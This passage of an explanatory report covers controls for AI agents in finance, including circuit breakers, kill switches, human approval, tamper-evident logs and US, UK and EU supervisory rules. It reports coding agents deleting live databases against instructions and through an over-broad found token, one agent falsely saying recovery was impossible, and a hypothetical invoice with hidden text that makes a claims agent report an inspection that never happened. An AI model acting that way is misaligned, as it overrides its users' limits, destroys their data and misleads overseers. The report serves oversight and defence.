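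Research on agents has mostly neglected how to undo a wrong action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered a way to roll back a bad decision. Even fewer dealt with effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

### Circuit breakers and Knight Capital

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that suspends an agent when a set limit is reached or a warning sign appears. The insurer could suspend its claims agent whenever payments in any 60 minutes reach £15,000, compared with about £10,000 in an ordinary hour. An agent paying £500 a minute would reach the limit after half an hour, so the £15,000 bound in the table would hold even if nobody was watching.

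The best evidence for automatic limits comes from a trading failure that involved no AI. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, the software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held an old program, which the new orders accidentally switched on. The old program should have stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the function that kept count and had not retested the program. The software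 turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight's unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. It relied on a person to notice problems on its main monitoring screen, which did not display the limits. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't have. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have stopped the software within about a second.

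Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While the trades were still going out, technicians made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old program as well. A firm whose agent starts making strange payments should stop the agent before looking for the cause.

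The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders before execution if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they look erroneous or duplicated. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had checked that the existing controls worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the order software itself went wrong. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

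The rule covers securities trading, but the insurer could copy its design by putting the £15,000 limit between the agent and the payment system. The insurer could also compare what leaves the software with what entered it, a check that the SEC found missing at Knight. If customers have submitted 50 claims in an hour and the agent has made 60 payments, something may be wrong even though both caps allow the payments.

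A breaker can also trip when nothing is wrong. After a storm, honest claims might reach £15,000 within an hour, just when customers most need their money. If a breaker counts suspicious documents, an attacker could shut the agent down by sending dozens of them. The insurer can reduce both problems by deciding in advance what the agent may still do. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that an agent fall back to read-only advice when its tools fail. A suspended claims agent could keep reading claims and proposing payments for staff to release, although about 50 claims an hour would soon overwhelm a small team. Staff also need kill switches so that they can stop an agent for reasons that no automatic rule covers.

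### Segmented environments and the Replit deletion

Firms segment their systems, separating test data from live data and one business area from another, so that a mistake in one can't reach the rest. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent had direct access to it because the app used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The team had told the agent not to make changes, including 11 times in capital letters, but nothing outside the model enforced those instructions.

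After the deletion, the agent wrote that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The agent may have invented its answer or, as SaaStr suggests, had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Either way, a firm shouldn't rely on the agent that caused the damage to explain how to repair it. Staff need their own recovery instructions and need to test them before an incident.

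Replit responded by separating the two databases automatically. According to Replit's documentation, its agent now works with live data through a read-only copy. Customers can restore a live database to an earlier moment, up to 7 or 28 days back depending on what they pay. Separating the databases is a sound fix for a coding agent, which rarely needs to write to live data. But the claims agent's job is to change live records, so the insurer can separate it from other systems but not from the claims file.

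In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that worked across the whole account at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains for Railway that people who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but requests sent by software took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to software requests, the route an agent was most likely to use.

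The backups had also seemed to be gone. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's founder said they were on the same volume, or storage unit, as the live data. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. An insurer should keep at least one backup that none of its agents' logins can delete.

Restoring a backup can itself do damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring an earlier copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since. An insurer could end up paying claims twice. Suppose an agent damages the claims system on Tuesday afternoon, and staff restore it to its state on Monday morning. The 400 claims that the agent paid on Monday would appear unpaid, and it might pay them again, costing about £80,000. If the payment system deletes the idempotency keys it uses to detect duplicates after 24 hours, it would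 accept many of these payments as new. Staff would have to compare the restored claims records with the bank's record of payments made before restarting the agent.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Limits on each agent don't prevent one agent's mistake from becoming another's input. McKinsey calls this "chained vulnerabilities". In its example, a lender's data agent counts short-term debt as income. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 and has just borrowed £6,000. The data agent reports an income of £36,000. The scoring agent receives only that figure, so it can't detect the mistake and gives a higher score. The approval agent grants the loan because the score is good.

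The scoring and approval agents have followed their instructions. If the lender allows loans of up to half a year's income (an invented rule), the error adds £3,000 to the largest loan this applicant can get. The data agent can't lend money, so a payment cap on it would be pointless, but its flaw affects every similar applicant until somebody finds it. To estimate its blast radius, the lender has to trace its output to the agents that act on it.

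Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, note that an agent may reject, revise or adopt a wrong statement from another agent. They planted errors in groups of agents answering factual questions, and built a model that used measurements of single agents to predict how far each error would spread. Its predictions matched the observed ranking fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method. When they gave retrieved evidence to an agent that the model had identified as weak, the groups' accuracy was an average of 19 percentage points higher than without the evidence, and the amount of text processed rose by 16%.

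These were question-answering tasks with Qwen models, so the numbers don't apply to lending, but the remedy probably does. The lender could give the scoring agent the applicant's payslip as well as the data agent's total. Adding more agents that all read the same total would help less. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that an agent is more likely to adopt a planted error when several others repeat it, so agents that share a single source can appear to confirm it independently.

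### A scenario of many firms moving together

A similar chain could connect firms that have no dealings with each other, if their agents react alike to the same news. This scenario is hypothetical, but the Bank of England has warned about it several times in 2026. In June, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents could amplify market swings if they reacted in unison (Constantin (2026), *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that such agents could threaten liquidity, the ease of buying and selling without moving the price (Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee extended the concern to payments in its November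 assessment.

Suppose 40 companies each keep £50 million at the same mid-sized bank and let agents manage their cash. After a false report that the bank is in trouble, all 40 agents move the money elsewhere within minutes, and the bank loses £2 billion in deposits. Every transfer goes to an approved account and stays within its company's limits. Each company set those limits without counting harm to the bank, so none has a cap that would prevent it.

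The EFR suggests adding random delays so that agents don't all act at once. If the delays spread the 40 transfers evenly over four hours, the bank would lose £500 million an hour and would have some time to deny the report. However, a company that waits may be the last to get its money out, so each has a reason to skip the delay unless the others also accept it.

The EFR also recommends using a variety of models and data sources. Variety may help less than it seems to, since models from three developers all sold their holdings when Wang and Saxena showed them the same fake headline. If circuit breakers that respond to market stress suspend the agents at 40 companies at once, the false report does less damage, but staff at those companies suddenly have to make all the ordinary payments by hand.

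## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown

An insurer can have a person approve each of its agent's payments before the money leaves, which the industry calls "human in the loop". It can also let the agent pay by itself while staff watch and step in if something looks wrong, which is called "human on the loop". An approver can stop a false £450 claim before it is paid, but a supervisor who notices it ten minutes after the payment can stop only later payments. By then the claims agent, which can make up to 60 payments an hour of up to £500 each, could have sent £5,000.

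The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft guide from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, lists approval in advance and supervision among six forms of oversight. It suggests approval in advance where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim. Its example of supervision is a chatbot that alerts staff when a customer becomes frustrated. In either form, the overseer needs the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An employee who can watch the claims agent's payments but has to find a manager before stopping them lacks the authority, and a 20-minute search could cost £10,000.

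### The cost of reviewing 400 claims

Reviewing all 400 of a day's claims at three minutes each takes 20 hours, or the full-time work of two and a half people. Reviewing 5% of them takes one hour.

Whether 20 hours of review a day is too much depends on how long staff would take to settle the claims without the agent. If they needed 15 minutes per claim (an invented figure), 400 claims would take 100 hours, so the agent would still save 80 hours a day with a person approving every payment. Full approval is therefore practical for this agent, and Allianz already leaves the payout decision to staff in Project Nemo. But full approval would end instant payment at night and at weekends, unless the insurer paid reviewers to work then.

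If the insurer reviews only 5% of claims, the only safeguards on the other 380 are the agent's permissions, its payment caps, the ordinary fraud checks and whatever the sample reveals. A random sample finds common faults quickly. If a fault affects one claim in ten, there are 40 wrong decisions a day, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Rare faults can go undetected for much longer. If a fraudster gets one false £450 claim past the agent each day, each claim has a 5% chance of being sampled. On average, it would take 20 days and about £9,000 in false claims for one to be sampled, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as false.

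The insurer can do better by selecting some claims for review based on risk, such as those above £400 or those payable to a recently changed bank account. It should still pick others at random, because fraudsters may work out which claims are reviewed.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the false £450 claim reaches an approver with a short summary from the agent saying that the washing machine leaked, staff have inspected the damage, and the invoice is valid. No inspection happened; the agent took the statement about it from hidden text in the invoice. An approver who reads only the summary cannot know this.

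| Subject | The agent's summary | A screen built from the original records |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Staff have inspected it | No inspection on file |
| Invoice | Valid, for £500 | The invoice itself, beside all the text that the software extracted from it |
| Payee | The policyholder | The policyholder, whose bank details changed nine days ago |
| Earlier claims | Not mentioned | Two other leaks in 14 months |

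Ordinary software should build the second screen using data from systems that the agent can't change. The most useful thing to show is often any difference from the last known record, because a thief usually has to change something before diverting a payment. Showing the extracted text beside the invoice would also reveal any passage too small or pale to notice on the page.

Each approval must apply to one exact payment. If the agent can change the amount or the account after approval, the approval gives no protection. The payment program should compare the order with the approved version and refuse it if any detail differs.

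### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly paid out nearly $900 million after three people had reviewed the transaction. No AI was involved. Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them, mostly out of its own money, the loan's entire principal, which was not due until 2023.

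Judge Jesse Furman's opinion in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021) explains how Citibank sent out the principal of Revlon's loan when it meant to send only interest. The loan software required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account. Directing it there required filling in three fields, but staff filled in only one. A contractor entered the transaction, a second contractor checked it and a Citibank manager approved it, and all three believed that the one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. The warning probably didn't look alarming, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank anyway.

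The second and third reviews added little because each reviewer checked the same entries with the same mistaken belief about how the software worked. A screen showing the $900 million about to leave beside the $7.8 million due would have let the manager see the discrepancy without understanding the software. An automatic rule comparing the two amounts would have detected it even without the manager.

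Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned his ruling in 2022, after two years of litigation.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. An insurer might give approval work to its newest staff because the work looks simple. The study suggests this is risky, although reviewing claims is different from reading mammograms.

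People also miss things they rarely encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to find tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If four of the insurer's 400 daily claims are false and approvers miss 30% of them, about one a day gets through. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but its approvers may then miss a larger share of them.

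In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to AI safety, ahead of misaligned incentives at 27%. These are opinions and don't measure how often reviewers defer to a model. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, thinks training alone won't help. It recommends adding friction at the point of review and rewarding staff for the quality of their decisions as well as their speed.

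The Financial Stability Board recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything without changes. A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of careless reviewing, because if the agent is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer should approve about 99% of its decisions. An insurer could learn more by including test claims with known faults. If a reviewer catches only 12 of 20, the insurer can roughly estimate how much protection the approvals give. It could also have reviewers decide some claims before they see the agent's recommendation.

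Asking for fewer approvals may help too. Anthropic wrote in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that constant requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. When Anthropic let its coding agent work freely inside a sandbox, requests fell by 84% internally. This figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

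### Officials' doubts and the case for approving irreversible actions

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board doubted the value of a human in the loop for governing AI and suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important. On 30 June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a person for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). Computer Weekly reported that she also spoke of "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks".

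Banks and insurers had raised the same difficulty at Bank of England roundtables in late 2025. The Bank's summary (2026) noted that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* gives the practical reason that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can go wrong at any of them.

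Under overall accountability, a senior manager would answer for the claims agent's results, including its limits, its testing and the number of people who monitor it. This has an advantage over making approvers responsible for each approval. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control, and someone who has to approve 400 claims in a shift is in roughly that position. Accountability doesn't itself stop a payment, but it gives the manager a reason to pay for controls that do.

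The officials' doubts apply most strongly to approving every action, which an insurer doesn't need to do. The claims agent may read a dozen records to settle a claim, and nobody has to approve those reads. Human review is most useful at the last step, because that step sends money the insurer may never recover.

The value of approval also depends on the amount at stake. If a reviewer costs £20 an hour (an invented figure), a three-minute review costs £1. Reviewing all 400 claims costs £400 a day, which is worthwhile only if it stops about one false £450 claim a day. For £50,000 payments, a £1 review is worthwhile if it stops one wrong payment in 50,000. A reviewer should spend far longer than three minutes on a payment that size, but the review would still be worthwhile even if it rarely stopped a wrong payment.

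For agents that carry out financial transactions, the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance suggested requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, and having people carry out payments instead of giving agents direct access to the payment system. The final guidance, published on 15 October, added that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A threshold based on value has to count related payments together, or an agent could avoid it by splitting one claim into two.

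People can also approve an agent's rules instead of its individual decisions. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new fraud detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the system helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. The bank did not separate the effect of the analysts' approvals from that of the rest of the system, but the arrangement gives analysts a few important decisions and time to test each rule on past transactions.

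### Logs that reveal tampering

Staff who supervise an agent need a record of its actions that neither the agent nor an intruder can change without being detected. The program that passes on the tool calls should write this record, because a model's own account of its work may be wrong.

A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

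*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If an intruder changes "paid £450" to "paid £45" in entry 200, the hash of that entry and all later hashes no longer match. The intruder could recalculate them all, so the insurer should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system that the intruder can't reach. Comparing the log with the latest copy then reveals any change to the entries it covers. This check can't prove that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or detect a payment made outside the program.

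The Financial Stability Board recommends recording the tools and data an agent used, its reasoning at each decision point and the outcome. It also wants firms to look for agents that search more databases or open more customer records than their tasks require. A log this detailed contains customers' private documents, so the insurer has to protect it as carefully as the claims files.

### Expected behaviour and false alarms

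To notice a problem early, the insurer has to know what the agent normally does. It could track how many claims the agent pays per hour, how many files it opens per claim and how much money goes to recently changed accounts.

Suppose the agent normally pays about 12 claims a day between £450 and £500. If such claims arrive independently, the daily number will usually vary by three or four, so an alarm set at 23 claims would rarely go off by chance. It would catch a fraudster who sends 20 false claims in a day but would usually miss one who sends two. Honest claims don't always arrive independently, so one burst pipe in a block of flats could also set off the alarm.

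Meghji, the specialist who warned about stopping agents in the middle of payments, told American Banker that the worst case is a "quiet disaster", in which a model makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. He regards this as a failure of monitoring, since nobody would think to use the kill switch. An alarm that compares the agent's decisions with last month's may also miss the problem, because last month's were slightly wrong too. An insurer would need to compare the agent's decisions with correct ones, such as those experienced staff reach on a sample of the same claims.

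Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose four of the 400 daily claims are false, and a monitor flags three of them along with 5% of the honest ones. Staff receive about 23 alarms, of which 20 are false. At three minutes each, checking them takes a little over an hour, which is manageable, but staff may get used to dismissing them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors in hospitals and clinics overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably justified, and people who are often right to override alerts learn to ignore later ones.

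Another AI model can do some of the monitoring by reading every log entry, comparing the agent's actions with its task and alerting a person when they seem not to match. The Financial Stability Board expects firms to need this kind of help as they use AI for more purposes, though people remain accountable. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. Letting the monitoring model pause payments is safer than letting it approve them, because it can make the same mistakes as the agent, and a mistaken pause takes up only a few minutes of somebody's time.

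### What a kill switch has to do

A kill switch lets an authorised person stop an agent and withdraw its access, whereas a circuit breaker acts automatically. Stopping the claims agent's model is only the first of four tasks.

The shutdown switch has to stop every copy of the agent, any other agent it has called, and any program that would restart it. It also has to revoke the agent's long-lived passwords, refresh tokens and short-lived tokens for single payments, because a thief who has copied them can use them without the agent. The payment system should check before each payment whether the token has been revoked. Otherwise, a five-minute token will keep working for up to five minutes after the shutdown.

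The third job is to deal with payments in progress, which may be at different stages.

| Payment when the agent stops | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| Waiting to leave | Hold it until a person has checked the claim |
| Sent, but with no confirmation | Ask the payment system what happened before sending anything again |
| Confirmed | Add it to a list for investigation, and ask the recipient's bank for help if it was wrong |

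A careless shutdown can itself cause losses. If staff assume that unconfirmed payments failed and resend them under new idempotency keys, some customers will be paid twice.

Finally, the insurer has to hand the work to people. At 15 minutes per claim, replacing the agent would take 12 or 13 claims handlers. The insurer probably doesn't have that many free, so it should decide beforehand which claims they will handle first, such as those from families who can't live in their homes.

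When something goes wrong with an agent, Meghji recommends in American Banker slowing it down first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and stopping it completely only as the last step. If each approval takes three minutes, two or three people could keep up with 50 claims an hour. This gradual response works well if the agent has made too many payments because of a fault in the software around it. If an attacker may be controlling what the model writes, the proposals it submits for approval are also suspect, and a full stop is safer.

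How fast the switch has to work depends on what the agent does. The claims agent would make about one payment in half a minute, so the insurer would gain little from a faster switch. How quickly staff notice a problem matters far more. For a trading system, half a minute could be too long, since Knight Capital's losses averaged about $5 million every 30 seconds.

### How ready banks are to stop an agent

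In the Wolters Kluwer survey from April 2026, 230 respondents were asked which part of AI incident response their bank was least prepared for. Of these, 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, 34% chose kill-switch protocols, and the other 28% chose helping affected customers or preparing for attacks.

American Banker added the two largest figures together and reported in its headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting. The survey doesn't support this, because respondents had to choose one weakest area from four. A bank with a reasonable kill switch could still have chosen it, and a bank with no switch could have chosen reporting, so the true share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%. The survey does suggest that many people responsible for AI risk at US banks don't trust their own arrangements for stopping a model.

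Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank also needs a rehearsed plan for using its kill switch. The plan should establish who has the authority, what triggers a shutdown, what replaces the agent, and who tells the regulator and customers. He doesn't consider a kill switch a control unless the bank has tested it in production. US examiners have begun asking who may intervene, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

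Stephen T, who responded to the Financial Stability Board's draft as a private individual, also asked for deactivation to be tested. He quoted the draft's warning that overriding agents' actions or repairing their effects "can be difficult or impossible". The insurer could test this on a quiet Sunday. Staff would start a harmless but unusual series of payments between the insurer's own accounts, without warning the people on duty, and measure the time from the first payment to the last.

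## What financial supervisors ask of firms

Supervisors' publications differ in legal force. A binding rule is law, and a supervisor can punish a firm for breaking it. A supervisory expectation is a supervisor's view of how a firm should meet its legal duties, so a firm that does something else should be ready to explain why. A firm can reject optional guidance without penalty. Most texts that discuss AI agents are expectations or optional guidance, while most of the binding rules that cover agents are older and don't mention them.

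### The gap in American guidance on models

In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask for public comments on how banks use them.

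The new guidance covers methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, but not software that only follows fixed rules. For example, a bank's lending agent might consult a statistical credit score while a policy engine checks each of the agent's tool calls. The guidance would cover the score, but not the agent that decides how to use it or the engine that can stop the loan.

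Banks still had to control their agents. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls on any system the guidance leaves out, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's version quoted in *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, a blog post by the vendor Cutover. Examiners also kept asking banks about their AI suppliers, the data their AI systems could reach, and their kill switches. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that by mid-October US and European supervisors were examining agents, security safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption.

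The April guidance is optional even for the models it covers. The federal regulation behind this policy, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, is binding on the OCC. Examiners may not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow guidance, and the OCC may not take enforcement action on that ground. Examiners may still criticise a practice that could endanger the bank or harm its customers. An examiner therefore couldn't object to a missing kill switch just because guidance recommended one, but could object if a faulty agent might cause serious losses before anyone stopped it.

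In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC further narrowed the grounds on which examiners can criticize banks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. These standards could make it harder for examiners to raise problems with agents early. For example, a bank's lack of a list of its agents may look like only a documentation problem until one of them makes a large payment that nobody can trace.

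### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. It is meant mainly for generative and agentic AI and covers ordinary banking work such as lending, payments and fraud detection.

Following a recent executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what US law and the OCC used to call artificial intelligence. The term could cover even a modest program that sorts customers' emails, because it doesn't require a system to exceed human ability. The OCC discloses that it used such systems to help prepare the framework, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

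The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that banks need not use it to assess themselves. They will probably read it closely anyway, because it indicates what an examiner may ask.

The OCC groups 16 areas of control into six "pillars". It doesn't supervise insurers, but its approach also works for the hypothetical insurer's claims agent. The last column of the table gives an invented question for that agent.

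| Pillar | What examiners consider | A question about the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Is there a written record that it may pay claims but not open them? |
| Risk | The consequences if its actions are wrong | How much could it wrongly pay before staff stop it? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Can anything outside the model refuse a payment? |
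| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Which manager answers for its payments? |
| Resilience | How the firm contains failures and keeps working | Who settles claims while the agent is suspended? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did staff last test the kill switch? |

The OCC suggests that stronger controls may be appropriate where a failure would do more harm. It classifies a use of AI by its possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", or how far the bank has handed decisions to the system. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The agent may already have sent money by the time staff find its mistake, whereas they can still correct an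 error in a draft.

### Rating the claims agent

The framework includes an example method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank might weigh. The table applies most of them to the claims agent and to a version of it that only proposes payments.

| Factor | Agent that pays claims | Agent that proposes payments |
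|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | Money leaves the insurer | A member of staff receives a suggestion |
| Reversibility | The insurer must ask for the money back | Staff discard the draft |
| Financial impact | Up to £100,000 a day, if the insurer sets that cap | Whatever staff wrongly approve |
| Autonomy | High for claims up to £500 | Low |
| Data sensitivity | Addresses, bank details and claim files | The same |
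| Permission scope | Read, decide and pay | Read and draft |
| Interdependencies | The payment system acts on its approvals | Staff check its work before the payment system acts |

Although both agents use the same model, the one that makes payments belongs in a higher tier than the one that only proposes them. Examiners may judge differently how high to place it. One might put it near the top because its payments are irreversible and nobody approves them. Another might choose a middle tier because £100,000 a day is a modest loss for a large firm, and reserve the top tier for an agent that can move a company's entire deposits. For an agent in a higher tier, an examiner might look for tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent testing.

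Consequences are a better starting point for classifying an agent than likelihood, because a bank can calculate its largest possible loss far more reliably than it can predict the success of an attack nobody has tried yet. However, this approach does not account for how likely a failure is. Models differed widely on PromptArmor's tests of hidden instructions, so two banks using different models could give their agents the same permissions and tier but face very different odds of a successful attack.

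The OCC's factors are also a reason to review agents after every material change. A bank that classified its agents only at purchase would miss later changes, such as a higher payment limit.

Most American banks have a state supervisor as well as a federal one. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state supervisors' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, not by deposits. Several of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, have national charters, so the OCC supervises them.

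### What the FCA expects in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how banks and insurers treat their customers. On 24 November 2026, it set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if someone else supplies it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks this creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

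These expectations rest on binding rules. The Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. An insurer that lets an AI agent reject claims without human review can foresee that some rejections will be wrong. It would struggle to defend itself by citing the model supplier's promise of high accuracy.

Customers may also use their own agents to deal with firms. The FCA expects a firm to work out how it would recognise an agent, what the customer has agreed to and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. For example, a policyholder's agent might submit a £180 claim for a carpet and the insurer's agent might pay it, with no person involved on either side. If the policyholder later denies making the claim, the insurer will need evidence that the policyholder's agent had permission to make it.

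The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent and what liabilities they would take on by doing so, but it leaves the decision to them. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that separate guidance for consumers describes approving each transaction or letting an agent act within preset limits, neither of which is compulsory. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) tells insurers that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has outlined good and poor practice.

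The FCA is firmest with companies that have no financial licence. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that a company must check whether it needs authorisation once its agent starts moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. An app that compares savings rates might launch without a licence but need one after an update that lets it move the customer's savings. Calling itself a technology provider wouldn't exempt the company, because Parliament decides which activities need authorisation.

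In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was planning a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology companies, but had not set a date as of its November page. An agent can concern several regulators at once, as Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* notes in its account of a March 2026 paper by Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. For instance, if the claims agent reveals one customer's medical report to another, the insurer may have to answer to both the FCA and the data protection regulator.

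### Binding resilience rules in the European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks and insurers since January 2025. It does not mention AI agents, but an agent that can change records or send payments is part of the technology it covers.

DORA comes close to making least privilege a legal duty, because it requires firms to limit access to systems and data to what approved tasks need. The detailed rules under the act also require firms to separate duties and to avoid shared accounts as far as possible, so that they can identify who did what. An EU insurer would find it hard to defend letting its agents share one service account.

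The act also requires a firm to test its plans for restoring systems and, after an incident, to check and reconcile the recovered data. These checks would help stop an insurer from paying claims twice after it restores a backup. If a firm classifies an incident as major, it must send the supervisor a first notice within four hours. A single false £450 payment would almost certainly not count as major.

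Firms remain fully responsible when they use outside technology suppliers. Their contracts must cover terms including access to information, security and termination, and firms need a plan for leaving suppliers that support critical work. An insurer that uses an AI agent to pay claims might find it harder to leave its model supplier than it expected from the contract, because another model may behave differently with the same instructions and tools. The insurer would have to test the replacement before letting it pay claims.

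The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has concentrated on attackers who use AI. According to Deloitte's *AI-enabled cyber threats are no longer a future concern*, it asked banks to assess the threat and submit action plans with concrete measures, resources and deadlines by 31 October 2026. The ECB's focus areas include suppliers, recovery and faster repair of software flaws. Work in these areas would also help protect a bank's own agents, but the request didn't limit what those agents may do.

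The EU's AI Act is a separate binding law, and in December 2025 Reuters reported uncertainty about how it would treat agents in finance. The act places its strictest duties on listed uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. The list probably covers an agent that decides whether somebody gets a loan, but it does not include settling household claims.

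### Singapore's draft guidelines

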